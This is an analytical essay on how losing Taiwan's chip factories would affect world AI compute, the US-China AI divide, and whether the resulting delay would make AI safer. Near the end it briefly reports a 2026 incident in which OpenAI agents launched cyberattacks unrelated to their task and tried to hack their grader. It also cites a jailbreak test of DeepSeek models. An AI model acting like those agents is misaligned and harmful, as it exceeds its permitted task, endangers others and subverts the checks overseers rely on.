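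New compute has been growing about 2.5-fold a year. At that rate, about 36 million H100-equivalents will arrive in 2026, bringing the total to 57 million. If Nvidia's output of 23 million H100-equivalents is about two thirds of all new AI compute, the industry will add about 35 million, close to the estimate based on growth. The same growth would add 89 million in 2027. Epoch AI sees some signs that growth is slowing, but they are not statistically significant.

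Good data on chip failures are scarce. Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s and reported in 2024 that faulty chips or chip memory had interrupted training roughly 200 times in 54 days. If every interruption had meant a dead chip, about 8% of the chips would fail in a year at that rate. Technicians can repair some faults, so 8% is probably too high for peacetime, but spare parts would be harder to get in a war. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* notes that AI chips generally last several years, though their exact lifetimes are disputed.

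The hardest number to estimate is $s$, the share of new chips that would still arrive. In the first year, an $s$ of 10% would equal about five weeks of normal deliveries, which chips already on ships, in warehouses and in server factories outside Taiwan might cover. In the second year, 10% would be about 3.6 million Blackwell chips. That is three quarters of the most that TSMC's Arizona fab could supply, and the chips would still need to be packaged. If only Chinese production survived, $s$ would be closer to 1 or 2%.

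The table gives the world's AI compute, in millions of H100-equivalents, if the war starts at the beginning of 2027. In the war scenarios, the same amount of new compute arrives in both years.

| Share of expected 2027 supply that arrives each year | End of 2026 | End of 2027 | End of 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No war, growth continues | 57 | 141 | 352 |
| 30% | 57 | 79 | 99 |
| 10% | 57 | 61 | 65 |
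| 2% | 57 | 54 | 51 |

With 10% of the expected supply, the world would have slightly more compute after two years than before the war, but less than a fifth of what it would have had without one. If less than about 5% arrived, the total would shrink because chips would fail faster than they were replaced. Even if 10% kept arriving every year, the total would level off at about 111 million, less than the world would have had by the end of 2027 in peacetime.

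These totals are uncertain. Epoch AI's ranges for each kind of chip typically span a factor of two, and an H100-equivalent measures a chip's rated speed, not its performance in practice. But the main result doesn't depend much on the starting total, because the industry now adds more compute in a year than it had at the start of that year. Losing the new chips therefore matters far more than losing 8% of the old ones.

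Existing AI models would keep running as long as the data centres had electricity and staff. Some data centres would even grow for a few months as they installed chips that manufacturers had already delivered. Epoch AI counts chips on delivery, which can be well before anyone installs them. AI progress would continue despite slower growth in compute, because developers could improve their software and get better models from the same chips.

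The most advanced AI projects could keep growing for longer than the industry as a whole. The leading AI companies use less than half of the world's AI compute, so they could rent or buy more from other users, or a government could seize it for them. A company with 5% of the world's compute could, in principle, quadruple its computing power by raising its share to 20%, even if the total never changed. OpenAI's computing power has been growing about fourfold a year, so an increase of that size would match one year of its usual growth, and finding more after that would be much harder.

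### How long would it take to replace Taiwan?

Published estimates of the recovery time range from less than two years to well over a decade, partly because they measure different things. One estimate circulating by early 2026 is that other chipmakers would need 20 months to catch up with TSMC. Newkirk and colleagues interviewed a designer who guessed that the industry could restore TSMC's capacity elsewhere in about two years. A government expert in the same study was more cautious, because the industry would also have to replace a huge amount of engineering talent.

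The bleakest forecast, made in 2022, was that world chip production would fall to early-2000s levels for perhaps 15 years. It assumed that war or an embargo had destroyed Taiwan's whole chip industry, including its suppliers of specialised materials, and that the rest of the world would have to relearn much of what Taiwan's engineers know. The forecast covered all types of chips and was made before TSMC opened its first Arizona fab.

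Two years looks too short to build new leading-edge fabs. TSMC announced its first Arizona fab in May 2020 and reached volume production four and a half years later. A TSMC fab in Japan took about three years, but it makes older kinds of chip. Both projects had help from experienced engineers in Taiwan, who might be unavailable after a war. Governments could speed up the work by waiving permits and paying whatever it cost, but they couldn't quickly get more EUV machines or people who know how to run them.

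Fifteen years looks too long for AI chips, because AI companies need only a modest share of Taiwan's advanced wafers and could outbid other buyers for those that remain. The first big improvement would come from new packaging plants, which are simpler to build than fabs. Amkor plans to go from groundbreaking to production in Arizona in a little over two years. AI chip production might therefore partly recover in two or three years if the Arizona fab kept running, but returning to 2026 output could easily take five. Reaching the level that production would have grown to without a war would take much longer.

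A war would also reduce the money available for rebuilding. Bloomberg Economics estimated in February that a war between the United States and China over Taiwan would cost the world economy about $10.6 trillion in its first year, or 9.6% of global output (Insurance Journal, 2026). AI companies might have to cut their spending on data centres even if they could find the chips. But a chip shortage would also mean that companies that already owned chips could charge more for their use.

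### Would the United States or China lose more?

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that the West would lose more than China from an invasion of Taiwan. They are right about new chips, because the United States would lose most of its supply while China could keep making Huawei's. China is also preparing to do without TSMC. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, its regulators are considering a rule that would stop Huawei, Alibaba, ByteDance and other companies from having advanced chips made abroad.

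But the United States already has far more chips. If the American and Chinese shares of AI compute sold since 2022 (72% and 10%) still hold at the end of 2026, the United States will have about 41 million H100-equivalents and China 5.7 million. The Chinese figure is probably too high, because Nvidia's market share in China collapsed in 2026. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has only 7% of the computing capacity of the largest American one, SpaceX's Colossus 2.

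China's chip supply also depends on foreign memory and smuggling. Epoch AI estimates that about a third of Huawei's 2026 chips use foreign memory that was smuggled or stockpiled before export controls tightened, and that the stockpile will run out this year. With only Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory, Huawei's output would be about 1% of Nvidia's, rising to around 1 million H100-equivalents a year by 2028. Smuggled AI chips made up about a third of China's total compute at the end of 2025, and there would be few left to smuggle after a war.

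Suppose the United States got no new chips after 2026, while China added 1 million H100-equivalents a year and both lost 8% of their chips annually. At the end of 2031, the United States would still have about 27 million H100-equivalents and China about 8 million. The gap would be wider in practice, because Huawei's software makes its chips harder to use. When the Chinese company DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei chips, it couldn't complete a training run even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia chips.

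China could overtake the United States if the shortage lasted and its memory makers expanded quickly. In an optimistic scenario for Chinese memory production, Epoch AI calculates that Huawei could make 12–18 million H100-equivalents in 2030. At that rate, if the United States got no new chips, China would pass it in about 2031. But American fabs would probably be producing AI chips again well before then. China's fabs could also suffer in a war, since they need imported parts and either side might attack the other's factories.

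China's wider economy would also suffer badly. Epoch AI considers it more exposed to chip shortages than America's. Even a blockade without a full-scale war would shrink China's economy by about 7% and Taiwan's by nearly 40% in the first year, according to estimates by the Institute for Economics and Peace on Vision of Humanity.

The United States would lose more future compute than China but would probably keep a large lead for several years. A peace settlement could change that lead faster than either country's factories could. If Taiwan's fabs survived, China might demand access to them, or an end to export controls, as a condition for lifting a blockade.

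### How likely is a war over Taiwan?

China has been building up its forces for years and has developed barges for landing troops and vehicles on beaches. American officials say that Xi Jinping has told the army to be ready by 2027 for a war over Taiwan. Such an instruction would not mean he has decided to fight, and Bloomberg Economics said in February 2026 that war did not appear imminent.

Around the start of 2026, traders on Manifold, a forecasting site that uses play money, put the chance of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan at about 22% by the end of 2027 and 37% before 2030. Both work out to about 11% a year. If that annual risk is still right, the chance of an invasion before 2030 is now about 29%, because nearly a year has passed without one.

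These forecasts are rough. Traders betting play money have little reason to correct odds they think are wrong, and nobody has a track record of predicting wars between great powers. The forecasts probably also leave out blockades, and a long blockade could stop the fabs without an invasion. Other Manifold markets gave higher odds to a more limited conflict. The chance of losing Taiwan's AI chips for at least several months could therefore be higher than the chance of an invasion.

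## How far have the American and Chinese AI industries already separated?

The two industries have separated furthest in chips. American rules limit which chips Chinese companies can buy and, since November 2026, how many they can rent abroad. China is also steering its companies away from some foreign chips they could still get. Research, people and open-weight models still move between the two countries, and Chinese developers remain only months behind American ones despite having far less compute.

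### Buying chips, renting them and smuggling them

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but the restrictions have not tightened every year. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs American export controls, began reviewing sales of Nvidia's H200 case by case instead of presuming that it would refuse them, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS revises license review policy for advanced computing commodities*. The H200 is a powerful chip, though no longer Nvidia's best. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that three million H200s would have given China more compute than it could make for itself until at least 2028.

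China turned down much of this offer. The consultancy BCG (2026) reports that ByteDance, Nvidia's largest Chinese customer, and other big technology companies have not had permission to deploy the chips, and that state-funded data centres must use only domestic ones. The government hopes Huawei will improve faster if its customers cannot buy foreign chips. The separation in chips is therefore partly the result of Chinese policy, and it would probably continue even if the United States dropped its controls.

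Chinese companies could also use Nvidia chips without importing them, by renting computing power abroad. King (2026) calculated in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* that renting even a modest share of American cloud compute could be adding over 60% to China's own. Cornelißen (2026) writes in *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* that Nvidia chips abroad were reportedly decisive for Kimi K3, the model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in July.

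A BIS rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 closes much of this route. Exporters now need a licence if they know their chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies with headquarters or a parent in China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the threshold at 12 million units of "total processing performance", an official measure of chip speed. That equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100s, or 330 of its newer B200s. A Chinese company can still rent enough compute for ordinary business, but not enough to train a leading model.

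An operator can't easily avoid the threshold by spreading chips across several data centres, because data centres that are linked to share work count as one. The rule also applies if a data centre bought its chips for other customers and later turns them over to Chinese customers. Data centres already above the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence, so most of the effect is still to come.

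The same rule restricts what Chinese companies can have made in Taiwan. TSMC could previously check a Chinese design and manufacture it if the chip was too weak to fall under American controls. BIS now presumes that the controls cover such advanced chips. TSMC has therefore halted affected orders on its 16-nanometre and more advanced processes unless the customer has a licence, sources told Reuters (*TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs*, The Straits Times, 2026). Chinese designers will mostly have to use 28- and 40-nanometre processes, without HBM or advanced packaging. Most leading AI chips need 7 nanometres or better, and some Chinese designers were getting 7-nanometre chips from TSMC until the rule took effect.

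Smuggled chips still reach China. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought in between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents through 2025. The range is wide because the evidence is indirect. For example, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. BIS now requires licences for advanced chips going to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American-owned customers. *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Tang, 2026) reports that Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive in November after scrutiny of ties to a former head of Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China.

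All this has left China with a small share of the world's compute, though estimates differ. Epoch AI's count of chips sold since 2022 implies a sevenfold American lead. An analysis that BCG cites puts the lead at eightfold. King projected that Chinese companies would own less than 5% as much compute as American ones in 2026, an American lead of more than twentyfold. None of these figures includes compute that Chinese companies rent abroad.

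A war that destroyed fabs would reduce the supply of chips for everyone, whereas export controls leave the chips that Chinese companies can no longer rent available to other customers. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that data centres in Asia are already approaching American customers to replace Chinese demand. The controls slow Chinese developers, but they may slightly speed up American ones.

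### Can China replace what it has lost?

Until recently, even China's domestic chips contained foreign parts. A teardown of Huawei's best chip of 2025, the Ascend 910C, found processors made by TSMC and memory from Samsung or SK Hynix. Of the 1.5 million AI chips that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026, only about 240,000 will use Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Another 750,000 will use slower memory that Chinese companies can supply.

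China's main memory maker, CXMT, is expanding quickly. Analysts expect the wafers it devotes to HBM to rise from 5,000 a month at the end of 2025 to 100,000 in 2028. But more memory alone won't close the gap with Nvidia, because Nvidia's chips do more computing with each gigabyte. As a rough formula,

$$\text{gap in output} = \text{gap in usable memory} \times \text{gap in compute per gigabyte}.$$

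Epoch AI estimates that if Huawei had only Chinese high-bandwidth memory (HBM), Nvidia would have 73 times as much usable memory in 2026 and get 2.7 times as much compute from each gigabyte, giving it about 200 times as much compute in total. By 2028, Nvidia's lead in memory would shrink to 11 times, but its lead in compute per gigabyte would grow to 9 times, leaving it about 100 times ahead overall. China would be catching up in memory supply, the part of the problem that money can solve fastest, while falling further behind in chip design and manufacturing.

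Lithography explains much of the second gap. Without EUV machines, SMIC prints fine patterns by exposing the same layer several times, which is slower and causes more defects. Epoch AI doubts that Chinese-made advanced lithography machines will be ready before 2030. Huawei hopes to work around this by stacking layers of circuits, but its first AI chip of that kind is due in 2030, two years after Nvidia plans to release one.

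Chinese developers are nonetheless moving some work to domestic hardware. BCG notes that DeepSeek optimised its V4 model, released in April 2026, to run on Huawei chips, although it trained the model at least partly on Nvidia's. The delivery company Meituan says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese chips. Cunningham's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines this claim. If the claim is true, China can already train large models without Nvidia, though with fewer and slower chips than its American rivals have.

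### Rare earths: a threat held in reserve

China's strongest leverage against the chip controls is its hold on rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets and chipmaking. In September 2025 the United States extended its trade restrictions to companies at least half owned by blacklisted firms. On 9 October China announced that it would require licences even for some goods made abroad with Chinese rare earths, and would review any sales for making advanced chips case by case.

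Within weeks, the two governments agreed to suspend their new measures, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *BIS issues one year suspension of Affiliates Rule expansion*. China also agreed to issue general licences for rare earths, gallium, germanium, antimony and graphite, undoing some controls dating from 2023. The American suspension was due to end on 9 November 2026. A week after that date, Tang still described a "fragile truce on trade", but China has since threatened to retaliate for the new chip rule.

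Materials have therefore separated much less than chips. China has shown that it could hurt American chipmakers by cutting off materials, and that threat probably restrained American policy in 2025. Carrying out the threat would make it less useful, because a long cutoff would give other countries a reason to pay for their own mines and refineries. China's temporary helium ban was different because it was meant to protect China's own supply.

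### People

The American AI industry depends on researchers from China. The think tank MacroPolo studied researchers with papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2022. Among the top fifth, 47% had taken their first degree in China, but only 28% worked there, up from 11% in 2019. Another 42% worked in the United States.

Most of the leading Chinese AI researchers who settled in America have stayed. The Carnegie Endowment traced 100 who were at American institutions in 2019 and found 87 still at American institutions in 2025. The change is mainly among younger researchers who never leave China. Stanford's Hoover Institution found that more than half of the DeepSeek researchers whose careers it could trace had studied and worked only in China.

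Both governments have made it harder for people to move between the two countries, though not consistently. Since 2020 the United States has refused visas to many graduate students from Chinese universities with military links. In May 2025 it said it would "aggressively" revoke Chinese students' visas, but three months later President Trump said that 600,000 Chinese students would be welcome. That September the United States introduced a $100,000 fee for new applications for H-1B visas, which technology companies use to hire skilled foreigners. China created a visa for young scientists and engineers the following month. But the *Wall Street Journal* had reported in early 2025 that Chinese officials had told the country's leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States.

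American laboratories would find it hard to separate people completely by nationality. BCG describes an attempt in June 2026, when the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to a new model for all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States. Anthropic had to suspend it for every customer. A lasting rule of that kind could also prevent many of the industry's researchers from doing their work. For now, a ban on people moving between the two countries would probably hurt the United States more than China, because the United States would lose people whom China is increasingly able to employ.

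### How far behind are Chinese models?

Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14, according to Epoch AI's index of results on many tests. Government testers report similar gaps. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) put DeepSeek V4 about eight months behind (Digital Watch, *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*). Britain's AI Security Institute found that leading open-weight models, most of them Chinese, trailed by four to seven months in cyber skills, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, adds that the gap was somewhat longer on extended cyberattack exercises than on narrow tasks.

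The better-supported estimate is that American models lead by four to eight months, although some reports suggest that the gap has closed. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) pointed to Kimi K3, which beat Anthropic's and OpenAI's best public models in one website-coding comparison. Caixin Global's *US and China reach near parity in AI model performance, report finds* (2026) cited Stanford University's AI Index, which put the performance gap between the top American and Chinese models at 2.7%. But two models can score almost the same on everyday requests and differ widely on hard ones. CAISI found Kimi K3 well behind American models at exploiting software flaws, although NIST, CAISI's parent agency, notes that this result came from a single benchmark of 41 tasks.

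China is surprisingly close to the United States for a country with perhaps a tenth of the compute. One reason is that following takes fewer resources than leading, since a follower knows which ideas worked. Another is distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a more capable one. A White House adviser has accused Moonshot of distilling an Anthropic model, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. China's lag is therefore small partly because the two industries are still connected, and it would probably grow if those connections were cut.

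There are early signs that the separation is slowing Chinese developers. The Business Times reports that Z.ai, another leading Chinese developer, missed its November date for GLM-5.5 partly because American companies had become better at blocking distillation. The new chip rule could push the model into 2027. Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or longer if it loses all overseas compute. Both accounts come from anonymous sources, and a company hurt by the rule may have reason to exaggerate.

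If Moonshot is right, a simple calculation shows what the delay would mean. Suppose a developer's new model is $L$ months behind the frontier on release, and the developer waits $I$ months before releasing another. If the frontier moves steadily, the developer's average lag is

$$L + \frac{I}{2}.$$

With $L$ at four months, doubling the interval between releases from six months to twelve raises the average lag from seven months to ten, and the lag just before each new release from ten months to sixteen. China's overall lag would grow by less than this if other Chinese companies released models in between, and by more if each new model were further behind at release.

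### What still crosses, and who is choosing sides

Open-weight models are the strongest remaining connection between the two industries. Total downloads of Chinese open-weight models overtook those of American ones in late 2025, according to BCG, and open-weight models are very hard to confine to one bloc. The November rule removed a control on exporting model weights that the Biden administration had written but the next administration had never enforced. Published research also moves freely between the blocs. China now produces about a third of the most-cited 10% of AI papers, more than the United States, so a ban on sharing research would hurt American researchers too.

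Commercial products have separated further. Frontier services from one country are mostly unavailable or politically suspect in the other. Apple uses Alibaba's AI in China and OpenAI's elsewhere. Software written for Nvidia chips usually needs rewriting to run on Huawei's. BCG expects each side to keep optimising its models for its own chips, which would make switching more expensive even where it is legal.

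Other countries are responding according to what they have to offer. Japan has invested in the American industry, with SoftBank putting more than $60 billion into OpenAI. The UAE and Saudi Arabia are building large data centres around American chips. Singapore's prime minister has offered to help the United States check how chips in Singapore are used. The European Union is trying to build an alternative around the French developer Mistral, whose revenue in early 2026 was only about 2% of OpenAI's. India works with the United States on infrastructure and with Europe on regulation while keeping some ties with China.

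Many poorer countries may adopt Chinese AI because it is cheap. In May 2026 China's top model cost $1.71 per million tokens (the word fragments that models process), compared with $11.25 for America's. But China may struggle to supply these countries with chips while it has too few for itself. They could therefore run Chinese models on American chips for years without clearly belonging to either bloc.

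### Do developers in the two blocs take different care?

American developers publish more about safety on average, but companies also differ within each country. In December 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, graded eight companies on their safety practices, relying heavily on what they disclosed. Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. America's Meta and xAI received a D, as did China's Z.ai and DeepSeek, and Alibaba a D−. Nationality alone doesn't explain the main gap, which was between the three leading American companies and the other five.

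Tests of the models show a larger difference. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that when CAISI used a common jailbreaking technique in 2025, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models tested. CAISI is part of a rival government, but bias is unlikely to explain such a wide gap. However, the evaluation covered only one Chinese company, and the models tested are now more than a year old.

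Published documents may also understate how much safety work Chinese companies do. China requires developers to assess public chatbots and register them with the government before launch, and the results mostly stay private. These checks focus heavily on political and other forbidden content, so they are weak evidence that companies test for loss of control or help with weapons. DeepSeek did publish safety tests of its R1 model in the journal *Nature* in 2025, eight months after releasing the model.

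It is hard to tell whether separation has made companies less careful. The Chinese companies published little about safety before the latest controls, and they have less money and compute to spend on testing. If separation reduced care, their safety records should have worsened as the controls tightened. Instead, Z.ai's and DeepSeek's grades rose from F to D between the institute's July and December 2025 reports, although the institute also changed some of its criteria.

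Separation has most clearly affected outside testing. In April 2026 Anthropic delayed the public release of its Mythos model so that the US government and selected companies could prepare for its hacking abilities. Britain's AI Security Institute, by contrast, planned to test Kimi K3 on its cyber benchmarks only after Moonshot had published the weights. By then, Moonshot could not withdraw the model if the testers found something dangerous.

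## Would a delay caused by war make AI safer?

The argument for yes is that the world would be better prepared by the time AI became dangerous. Developers need more chips to build more capable AI, so losing Taiwan's factories would slow them down. Meanwhile, researchers would keep working on safety, legislators would have time to pass laws, and the public would have time to understand what was coming.

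Some people in the industry already think they need more time. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that no company had solved alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the aims their developers intend) and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

But a war would help only if it slowed progress in AI capabilities more than it slowed safety work. It would also help less if the delayed progress arrived all at once afterwards.

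### Would capabilities slow as much as hardware?

One measure of AI's capabilities is the length of the software tasks it can complete with a 50% success rate, based on how long they take a skilled person. From 2019 to 2025 this length doubled about every seven months, while developers' compute also grew exponentially. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) models the two growth rates as proportional, so halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of task length.

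If each year of a war brought only a tenth of the new chips expected for 2027, then after allowing for chips that fail, the world's compute would grow by about 7% a year instead of 2.5-fold. That is about a fourteenth as fast on a logarithmic scale, so the length of tasks AI can complete would take around eight years to double instead of seven months.

That result describes the long run, though, and algorithms would keep improving for a while even if compute stopped growing. Whitfill and colleagues assume that

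$$\frac{dA}{dt} \propto A^{1-\beta}E^{\lambda},$$

where $A$ is how efficiently algorithms use compute, $E$ is the compute available for experiments, $\lambda$ is how much extra compute speeds up research, and $\beta$ is how quickly new ideas get harder to find. Suppose, for illustration, that $\beta$ is 1 and $E$ stops growing. Efficiency then rises by the same amount every year instead of the same percentage. The model's estimate of past progress is about 3.5-fold a year, so after $t$ years of frozen compute, algorithms would be roughly $1 + 1.25t$ times as efficient as at the start. After two years they would be 3.5 times as efficient, compared with 12 times in peacetime.

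Multiplying the gain in algorithms by the growth in chips gives a rough estimate of the delay. Two years of war would bring about a fourfold combined gain, which would take eight months in peacetime. Five years would bring nearly a tenfold gain, which would take just over a year in peacetime. So a five-year shortage would set the average developer back by about four years.

The leading developers would lose less time, because they could take chips from everyone else. If one of them quadrupled its share of the world's compute in the first two years of a war, it would make about 15 months' worth of peacetime progress and fall only nine months behind schedule. It would struggle to increase its share that much again.

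Algorithms might also depend on scale more than this calculation assumes. An earlier estimate had found a 22,000-fold gain in algorithmic efficiency from 2012 to 2023. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested innovations from that period in small training runs and could explain a gain of less than 100-fold. Most of the rest seems to come from innovations that help more as models grow, above all the transformer, the design behind today's language models. They estimate that the transformer's advantage over the design it replaced was about 77-fold at 2017 compute levels and about 350-fold at 2023 levels.

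This suggests that a chip shortage would slow algorithmic progress as well as hardware. Developers would keep the gains they had already made, since their existing chips would still work, but would miss further gains from training larger models. They might also overlook ideas whose benefits appear only at larger scales. The evidence is indirect, because the researchers trained models with at most 29 million parameters and extrapolated to models thousands of times larger. They also left out reasoning models and reinforcement learning, which have driven much of the progress since 2023.

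### Why AI gets cheaper, and why a war would interrupt it

However, the falling price of AI seems to suggest that progress could continue without new chips. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimate for Epoch AI that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls 13-fold a year. In January 2025, a score of 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents. If this fall were due to software alone, losing new chips would hardly matter.

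But newer chips do more calculations per dollar, and competition pushes down profit margins. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) tried to separate these causes. They found that prices fell 5- to 10-fold a year from April 2024. To remove most of the effect of competition, they looked at open-weight models, which any company can offer. After also removing the fall in hardware prices, they attributed about a 3-fold fall each year to better algorithms.

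In a war, the other causes would reverse. Chips would become scarcer and their owners could charge more, so the price of AI might rise even while the software improved. Algorithmic progress also depends partly on new chips, because developers use a lot of compute to find better methods and to train small, cheap models that imitate large ones.

The 13-fold figure is also weak evidence of how fast the most advanced AI is improving, because it tracks the cost of matching a score that some model has already reached. Other measures of price have fallen much more slowly. Zhu (2026) found in *The Price of Intelligence* that quality-adjusted prices only halved each year, and that the price of a completed task stopped falling because reasoning models use so much more text to complete it.

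Still, during a chip shortage, developers would keep every model they had already trained, and a threefold yearly gain from algorithms could let the same chips run three times as many copies of an equally good model each year. AI could therefore spread through the economy and through armies long after new chips stopped arriving.

### AI that does AI research

Whitfill and colleagues assume that compute limits research and that extra researchers, human or AI, would not speed it up. If AI systems can learn more from each experiment, the delay would be shorter than they estimate.

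Some evidence suggests that they can. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, gave AI models and 24 human experts eight open-ended research problems, such as choosing training data or improving a small language model. The model or expert designed the experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate AI agent, the same for everyone, wrote and ran the code. Each attempt had 40 hours of computing on one H100. The best model, Anthropic's Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient with experimental compute as the best human attempt at each problem, though the plausible range is 1.15 to 4.4.

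The efficiency of the leading models on this test has doubled every three months since December 2025. If that continued, the value of each experiment would grow 16-fold in a year, far more than the 2.5-fold growth in chips that a war would prevent. When Jaffe and Sherburn put their trend into a well-known forecasting model, the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028.

That conclusion is probably too strong for eight small problems with quick feedback. The quality of the final results, ignoring the compute used, doubled only every 14.6 months and did not accelerate. AI is reaching the level of human experts much sooner in each attempt, but its lead over them is growing much more slowly. The 40-hour limit also excluded the compute the AI researcher used to think. In a chip shortage, running AI researchers would take chips that their experiments also need.

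The effect of a war therefore depends heavily on when it happens. If AI needs several more generations of chips before it can run most AI research, losing Taiwan could delay that by years. If the chips already installed are enough, the war would come too late to prevent it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thinks this shift has begun. He wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors.

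### Would safety work gain?

Suppose a war makes AI take $k$ times as long to reach a dangerous level, and safety research continues at a fraction $f$ of its earlier pace. The amount of safety research done before that point changes by a factor of

$$k \times f.$$

In two years of war, the average developer would make about eight months of normal progress, so $k$ is about 3 and safety research could shrink by two thirds before the delay made AI less safe. But the leading developer is the most likely to build something dangerous first, and if it quadrupled its share of compute, its $k$ would be only about 1.6. Safety research would then have to keep more than 60% of its pace for the delay to make AI safer.

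Safety research probably could not keep that pace. Researchers need compute to train models with deliberate flaws, search for the causes of bad behaviour and test remedies. If chips became scarce, universities and non-profits would be among the first to lose access to them, and companies short of compute might cut safety experiments before they cut products that earn money. Much independent safety research also relies on donors whose wealth is tied up in technology companies, and a war over Taiwan would sharply lower the value of those companies' shares.

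Losing access to frontier models could be an even bigger problem for safety researchers. The best safety research uses these models, and much of it happens inside the companies that build them. A government at war might classify the models, or move the researchers to work on weapons and cyberdefence. It might also hurry to use AI more than it did before the war.

On the other hand, researchers now have much better material to study than they did a few years ago. Amodei argues that a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because models were too weak to deceive people or act on their own, and he compares studying those models to learning human psychology from bacteria. Current models can both deceive and act on their own. In 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents launched cyberattacks unrelated to their assigned task and tried to hack the system grading them. A war would not erase the models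 or the records of such incidents, so researchers who still had some chips could study them for years.

Amodei thinks even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if developers used it to improve alignment. But time gained through war would help much less if the people who could use it had lost their laboratories. Extra time with current models also may not reveal the problems that appear only in more capable ones.

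Lawmaking depends more on time than on compute. Amodei (2026), in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, points out that in the several years the US Congress can take to act, AI could go from a toy to something like a "country of geniuses" in a data centre. Slower AI progress would narrow this gap in speed. But legislators would also have to deal with the war, and voters who had watched AI stagnate for three years might see less reason to regulate it.

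### Hardware overhang

A delay can also make later progress more sudden. Suppose governments forbid developers to train larger models for two years but let chip factories keep running. Companies keep buying chips to serve their customers, building up what is called a hardware overhang, and researchers keep improving algorithms with small experiments. When the ban ends, developers can use all those chips and ideas together for training. They could skip several generations of models they would otherwise have built one at a time, and lose the chance to discover each generation's problems before starting the next.

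On current trends, the world's compute would grow from 57 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026 to 352 million at the end of 2028. If developers stopped training larger models for those two years, they would have about six times as much compute when they resumed. In practice the increase would be smaller, because companies would order fewer chips if they couldn't use them to build better models.

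If a war destroyed Taiwan's factories and deliveries stayed at a tenth of the number expected for 2027, the total would rise to only 65 million chips. Few of those would sit idle, because developers would still be free to train on them. When new factories opened, compute would grow from a low base as they produced chips. A war that destroys factories should therefore produce much less overhang than a pause that leaves them running.

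AI progress could still speed up after the delay. A blockade might leave the factories intact, and they could return to full output within months of its end, although they could not immediately make up the lost production. Researchers might also collect ideas that work only at a larger scale and try them all when chips became plentiful. And if the United States, Japan, Europe and China each rebuilt the industry at home to avoid depending on the others, the world could have more chip factories than before the war. Compute might then grow faster than it ever had in peacetime.

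People who have looked for overhangs in the history of other technologies have found few. The land speed record partly fits the pattern, but its burst of progress did not last, and few people were working on it. The US Navy may be another case. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 almost stopped battleship construction, and after it lapsed in 1936 the American fleet grew enormously. But the Second World War explains that growth better than any backlog from the treaty does, and the other great powers' navies show no similar pattern. The available fleet-size figures are also too unreliable to settle the question.

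The rarity of overhangs is only mildly reassuring, because few important technologies have ever been paused. The naval case shows how one could arise. While the treaty limited battleships, engineers kept improving aircraft, and the fleets of the 1940s relied heavily on carriers. Chip designers could similarly keep improving chips during an AI pause. If a war destroyed the chip factories, they could still design better chips but would have few places to make them.

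### War or agreement?

AI development could be delayed without a war. In July 2026, employees of leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for slowing AI development. It had 1,224 employee signatures when Mowshowitz wrote *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Mowshowitz notes that the signatories wanted governments to prepare for a slowdown, not to start one immediately. Their reason was competition, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a growing consensus that a slowdown may soon be necessary but that no company can risk slowing down alone.

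In September, Amodei proposed that AI companies first give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, so that others could check whether the companies were keeping their promises. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and democratic governments would seek a wider agreement with authoritarian ones. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) added proposals for legislation, including a speed limit to prevent AI from taking over the whole process of improving itself. Amodei still considers a complete stop or pause "both infeasible and undesirable".

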